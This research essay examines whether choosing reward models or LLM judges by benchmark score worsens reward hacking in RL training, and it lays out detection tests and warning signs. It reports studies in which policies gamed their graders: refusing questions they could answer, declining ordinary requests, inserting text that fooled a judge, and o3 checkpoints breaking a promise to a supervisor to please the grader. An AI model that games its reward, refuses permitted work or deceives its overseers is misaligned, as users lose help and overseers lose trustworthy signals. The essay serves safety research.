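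Testing on a smaller policy may save money. In the same study, true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gaps between the grader's score and true reward were similar. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both from 2022, and a more capable policy may find exploits that a small one can't. Extrapolating from a short run is also risky, because the researchers say their formula probably fails close to the starting point, which is the range a short run covers.

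### A schedule for the invented team

The hypothetical team uses a strong, slow judge as its trusted measure, and people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. None of the twenty candidate graders was built from that judge.

| Test | Graders | Material | Trusted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | All twenty | 200 prompts with 16 answers each | 3,200 |
| Best of 256 | The five shortlisted by the private test | 400 prompts with 256 answers each | At most 8,400 |
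| Disagreements | The same five | 20 disputed pairs for each of the ten pairings | 200, all by people |
| Short training runs | The best three | A fifth of full length, with five checkpoints | 6,000 |

The first test reuses the answers the team sampled to measure how much each grader's scores vary. It removes any grader whose picks are no better than random, and it shows how often the three judge prompts give several answers the same top score. The short runs use 60% as much of the budget as one full run, which leaves enough for one full run with the chosen grader.

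The team sets its rule for the second test before seeing any results. It finds each curve's peak on half of the prompts and measures the fall from there to n = 256 on the other half, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. If the two picks get different verdicts on a quarter of the 200 remaining prompts, the fall has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The team therefore disqualifies a grader that falls by more than 7 points. Suppose these are the shares of acceptable answers on the second half:

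| Grader | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader on the public benchmark | 58% | 66% | 71% | 69% | 60% |
| Downloaded runner-up | 58% | 65% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Best grader with the assistant's base model | 58% | 64% | 69% | 72% | 73% |

If the leader's curve also peaked at n = 16 on the first half, its fall is 11 points and the team drops it, even though it is the best of the three for best-of-16. The other two go on to the disagreement test. A grader that is wrong in most of its disagreements isn't automatically rejected, but the team reads the answers it misjudged and looks for a feature a policy could learn to copy. In the short runs, the team rejects a grader if the trusted score falls at two checkpoints in a row while the grader's own score keeps rising.

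The four tests can't reveal errors that the grader shares with the trusted measure, and they can also miss rare exploits. Suppose a certain phrase fools the grader, and the assistant initially writes it in one answer out of 10,000. The phrase would appear among 256 answers for only 2.5% of prompts, too few to bend the curve visibly. But a training run with 2,048 answers per step, like NVIDIA's, would produce it about 200 times in the first thousand steps even if training didn't make it more common, and each high score would make the assistant more likely to write it again.

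## Finding out whether selection makes reward hacking worse

The hypothetical team dropped the grader that led the benchmark because its picks got worse at large n. That shows one top-ranked grader was easy to exploit, but a grader drawn at random might have been just as bad. One bad grader therefore can't establish compounding, which is a claim about the method of choosing graders.

### What compounding requires

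Selection can make reward hacking worse only if it favours graders with particular errors, the policy can reach those errors, and training spreads or enlarges them.

Selecting graders that got lucky in the draw of questions can't favour a particular error, and selecting for benchmark-specific gain often doesn't either. For example, memorising some of the benchmark's questions inflates a grader's score without making it easier to fool on other prompts. But if the score is inflated because the grader learned to prefer boxed answers, a policy can exploit that preference.

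Whether a policy can reach a grader's error depends on how it searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a model small enough to solve exactly, in which a policy chooses among five outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. With one flawed grader, best-of-n first raises the true reward to about 0.68, but as n grows it increasingly picks a bad output and the true reward falls towards 0.10. A restricted search, which stands in for changing the prompt, can't move that far from the starting policy and ends at 0.60. With another grader, the overrated output is closer to what the policy already does, and even the restricted search ends up near 0.04.

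Training can spread a habit that the grader doesn't reward directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. In a simulated policy trained with GRPO, an unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. So if a grader prefers confident answers, training may also spread other habits that go with confidence.

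### How much is at stake

The best-of-n curve, d(a − bd), gives a rough idea of how much harm selection could do. It peaks at a²/4b, when d is a/2b. If selection raises b (the harm from the grader's errors) by 20% and leaves a (the initial rate of improvement) unchanged, the best attainable gain falls by one sixth and occurs at a value of d one sixth smaller.

Here are four invented cases:

| Chosen grader, compared with a random pick | a | b | Best gain | Reached at d | Gain at d = 3 |
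|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No different | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Errors cost 20% more | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.30 |
| Errors cost 20% less | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Errors cost 20% more, but reward rises faster | 1.1 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.83 | 0.60 |

In the third case, selection reduces reward hacking. This could easily happen. Suppose half of the twenty candidates overrate padded answers, and the benchmark has enough padded wrong answers to rank those graders lower. The top scorer then probably doesn't overrate padded answers, whereas a grader picked at random would half the time.

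The last case is harder to classify because whether selection helped depends on when the team stops training. The chosen grader can produce a slightly better policy than a randomly picked grader could, but a policy that trains too long against the chosen grader loses more.

The best gain can be more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning, where the formula is d(a − b log d), than in best-of-n. If a is three times b, raising b by 20% lowers the best gain by 27% in reinforcement learning, compared with 17% in best-of-n.

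### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how training spreads a grader's errors. In 814 runs, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the trained model on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers placed by hand.

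The open judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. At the default threshold of 50%, they accepted so many wrong answers that the policies rarely learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the judges' thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it, because its threshold was now 98%.

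Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, and this judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It refused to name only 1% of present-day capitals.

To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance built graders that copied a judge's rejections and differed only in their verdicts on the twelve answers.

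| Strictness of the copied judge | Rejected, of the twelve | Unseen former-state capitals Llama refused | Same for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 12 | 90% | not tested |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 8 | 91% | 81% |
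| Accepts 35% of answers | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The first two rows matter most because a developer might reasonably choose that level of strictness. Each row averages only three runs, but their results don't overlap, ranging from 0% to 13% with all twelve answers accepted and from 79% to 100% with all twelve rejected.

Llama also came to separate former states from present-day ones more sharply than its judges did. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. Qwen mostly didn't go this far, and in seven of eight comparisons it refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

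Training can also shrink an error. At the more lenient setting, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of Llama's former-state answers, but the trained policy refused only 7% of such questions. Llama seems to stop answering a kind of question only when the judge rejects most of its answers.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused under the strict judges, so training hadn't removed this knowledge. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but hardly changed how many, so the overall figures looked normal. Policies trained with strict judges refused to give known answers to 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

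A majority vote of all five judges didn't help. The vote was better than any one judge at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. Although the judges came from different developers, when one rejected a correct answer on the dataset with the capitals, at least two of three others usually did too.

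Some other errors hardly spread. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy learned to repeat it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. With an artificial grader, about 1% carried over when it accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule, and 67% when it accepted them for being long. The policy can detect whether an answer is long or whether a question is about a former state, so it can apply what it has learned to new questions. This suggests that a grader that has memorised a few benchmark answers is less dangerous than one that has learned to prefer a style or a kind of question.

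These results are good evidence that errors about a category can spread in training. They don't show that choosing judges by benchmark favours those with such errors, because Yue and Vance didn't choose their judges by public rank. The refusals count as reward hacking in a broad sense, since the policy earned more by refusing than by giving correct answers the judge would reject.

The experiments were also narrow. The policies gave short answers, a fairly strong KL penalty kept them close to where they started, and most conditions had two to six runs. A second category, questions about which country something is in, showed a similar loss on 2,569 fresh questions. The researchers couldn't test the mechanism on open-ended requests, because the judges' mistaken rejections there didn't cluster by category.

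### Why average accuracy can miss such errors

The twelve answers made up 1.6% of the training questions. On the invented team's benchmark, a category of that size would have 16 items. A grader that got all 16 wrong would lose at most 1.6 points, which is not much more than the score's standard error of 1.2. A grader with 16 errors scattered across the benchmark would lose just as much, but would be less likely to teach the policy to abandon anything.

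Yue and Vance's published error rates allow a rough comparison of four judges at the more lenient setting. The accuracy column is calculated from those rates, and the last two columns describe the Llama policies after training.

| Judge | Accuracy on Llama's answers | Rejected, of the twelve | Former-state capitals refused | True reward (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 75% | 6 | 42% | 81.0 |
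| OLMo | 75% | 5 | 7% | 83.5 |
| Mistral | 74% | 5 | 38% | 81.9 |
| Gemma | 73% | 2 | 3% | 82.5 |

Two of the judges were almost equally accurate, so choosing by accuracy would barely have separated them, yet Llama lost 42% of these capitals with one and 7% with the other. The least accurate judge did the least damage. Four judges are too few to establish a trend, and results for the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68% between runs, but the table shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how a judge performs in a single category.

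Breaking the score down by category works better, even with few items. If a grader is right 81% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get nine or more items wrong in only about one in a thousand 16-item categories. But someone has to think of the right category. Yue and Vance suggest taking the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. About nine in ten of these answers were right in their data, so the count doesn't need labels. With strict judges, it predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would refuse, but it predicted this poorly at the lenient setting.

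A reward model has no threshold, so the invented team has to adapt the check. It can compare the scores of a correct answer and a polite refusal. Suppose one of the two remaining graders does well overall, but on 11 of 14 questions about tenancy law it scores a correct answer below a reply that only recommends seeing a lawyer. An assistant trained with that grader will probably learn to refer tenants to lawyers instead of answering their questions.

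### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest policy's answers to build the next reward model, so errors might accumulate from round to round. If three rounds each raised b by 20% and nothing corrected the increases, the maximum gain on the best-of-n curve would fall by 42%.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found the opposite. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but in this study a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the people and served as the true reward. In each of four rounds, this large model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues then trained a small reward model on the labels and optimised a policy of 410 million parameters against it.

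In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between the grader's score and true reward had narrowed. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

The results depended heavily on which weights the policy started each round with. Restarting from the original weights was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better grader couldn't easily repair a policy that had already overoptimised. Averaging the old and new weights helped, but it didn't fix the worst runs.

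Each round included new labels for the kinds of answer the policy had just learned to write, so the new reward model could correct errors that the policy was exploiting. A team that instead chose a new grader each round from the same public leaderboard would not get this correction. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this leaderboard approach, and their models were very small by current standards.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

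A policy that can work out what its grader likes doesn't have to find the grader's mistakes by trial and error. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They measured this by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other read the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about what each party wants must be affecting what they do.

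The researchers applied this to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
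| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences more on neutral matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

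The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The researchers also didn't test different ways of choosing the grader. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that a policy won't reach a rare error. Højmark and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model read documents about reward models' preferences and then acted on them. This is speculation, but a popular grader with widely discussed biases might therefore be easier to exploit than an obscure one.

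### The case against compounding

The strongest reason to doubt that selection makes reward hacking worse is that accurate graders are often harder to fool. If so, choosing graders by accuracy would usually reduce reward hacking, even when the accuracy figure is inflated.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. He then measured how much training raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. With the smaller policy, the rise was 98% for a judge with an AUC of 0.74 and 37% for one with an AUC of 0.89. Over all 12 pairings of judge and policy, the rank correlation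 between AUC and this rise was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

This is decent evidence against compounding over a wide range of judges, but weaker evidence when choosing among good ones. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.89, yet they ended up between 37% and 85%. Wang also measured AUC on the policies' own answers, which a public benchmark doesn't contain. Even the best judge didn't clearly improve the policies' accuracy on new problems, whereas directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points.

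The mobile-agent experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports choosing accurate judges, but Zhang and colleagues found several cases in which a less accurate judge trained a better policy. Choosing the more accurate judge probably helps prevent reward hacking when the candidates differ a lot in accuracy, but helps much less when they are close.

Developers can also replace or update a grader before its errors do much harm. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the reward model alongside the policy. In every setting tested, the reward model became more accurate at judging individual steps and at predicting whether an attempt would succeed.

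In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the researchers changed the grader partway through training, raising the reward for two formatting features, and followed the policy for 400 steps. The policy's use of those features changed quickly and then levelled off. A stronger KL penalty lowered the final level but not how quickly it first changed, so a penalty may limit how far a new bias spreads without giving the team more time to notice it.

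Replacing a grader helps only if the new one has different errors. The top graders on a public leaderboard are often closely related, and the five-judge vote shows that even judges from different developers can share a doubt. The results on repeated rounds also suggest replacing the grader early, before the policy overoptimises.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to vary how the grader is chosen while holding the rest of training fixed. The closest is probably in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to agree with it, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others gave only a score. In the agreement figures below, 100 is a perfect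 match.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | The policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell sharply by the end |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
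| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A developer who compared the first and fourth judges by their agreement on fixed answers would have chosen the first, which led to severe reward hacking.

The high scores were misleading too. When the researchers read answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found it had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. So the judge that looked better by the reference judge's scores had also produced reward hacking, and GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as the reference judge, didn't detect it.

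This is good evidence that relying on a static test can lead to a bad choice of judge, but it isn't evidence of compounding. The judges differed in size, reasoning and training method, and the researchers didn't compare methods of selecting a judge from a pool of candidates.

### An experiment that could decide it

In the simplest direct experiment, researchers would choose one grader by public score, one by a private test and one at random, all from the same pool of candidates. They would then train identical copies of a policy, one against each grader, using the same prompts, number of steps and KL penalty, and compare true reward at equal KL divergence.

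With only one pool, though, the result would depend on the quirks of three graders. Repeating each training run would reduce the noise, but it would still compare the same three. A better design trains a separate policy with each grader in a large collection. The researchers can then draw twenty graders at random thousands of times, record which one each method would have chosen, and look up how the policy trained with that grader turned out. They can use the same runs to test other selection methods.

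The collection of graders has to be large. If public scores and training results are roughly normally distributed with correlation r, the top scorer of twenty graders will produce a policy that is, on average, 1.87r standard deviations better than a randomly chosen grader's. Public selection therefore does worse than random choice only if r is negative. It does worse than selection by a private test if r is lower for the public score than for the private one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, researchers would need about 85 graders if r is −0.3 and about 190 if it is −0.2. With the 17 graders that Malik and colleagues used in PPO training, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about −0.6 or stronger. Using small policies would make so many runs practical, but the experiment would be less realistic.

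The collection should include pairs of graders with the same base model and original training data. For each pair, a developer would revise one grader after reading its mistakes on the public benchmark and the other after reading its mistakes on a different set of the same size. Comparing the two would show the effect of tuning a grader to the benchmark separately from the effect of choosing graders by it.

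The researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence because some graders move a policy faster than others. At an equal number of steps, a faster grader might look easier to exploit only because its policy had moved further. They should make the comparison at several KL divergences, such as 5, 10 and 20, and interpolate between checkpoints. Since some KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, they should also report results at equal numbers of steps.

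True reward would have to be measured independently of the graders, with people marking a sample of answers from every policy. The policies that fooled GPT-4.1 are a good reason not to rely on a language model alone. The results should include the average and a breakdown by kind of question.

Low true reward doesn't prove reward hacking, since a grader can also be a slow teacher. The researchers should therefore measure how often the grader gives high scores to answers that people mark as bad. If that measure points the same way, they could read the results like this:

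| True reward at equal KL divergence | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Public score does worse than drawing lots | Compounding, even compared with chance |
| Public score beats drawing lots but does worse than the private test | Compounding compared with the private test only |
| Public score does as well as the private test, and both beat drawing lots | No sign of compounding |
| All three do equally well | Neither test helps to choose among these graders |

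The researchers should name the benchmark, the distances and the main comparison before training anything. Otherwise they could pick the combination that shows the largest effect, which would be another case of selection inflation.

### Warning signs during a run

A team with a run in progress can't wait for that experiment, but it can watch for the harm directly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions that went wrong within the first tenth of its training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the grader's score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still under 0.01, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a run is safe. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model was 43 points less accurate than the original. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more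 citations and legal jargon.

Accuracy on training answers can be falsely reassuring. In one of Haosen Wang's runs, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of the policy's most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, which could be noise. The policy had mostly become more consistent. Teams should check the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers to held-out prompts.

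Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The grader's score rises while the trusted score stalls or falls | Too few trusted verdicts |
| The grader accepts a growing share of wrong answers | The policy now makes only subtle mistakes |
| Within each prompt, the grader's scores stop tracking the trusted scores | The answers have become nearly equal in quality |
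| Answers gain length, citations or formatting | The prompts call for more detail |
| Refusals or vague answers concentrate in one kind of question | The policy really doesn't know the answers |
| The policy reasons about its grader or searches for grading files | The prompt mentions how the work will be marked |

The invented team checks all six at every saved checkpoint. If two appear together, it pauses the run and has people mark 100 answers from the current policy and 100 from an earlier checkpoint. The markers aren't told which is which. If the newer answers are worse, the team goes back to the last good checkpoint before changing the grader, because a policy that has already overoptimised may not recover.
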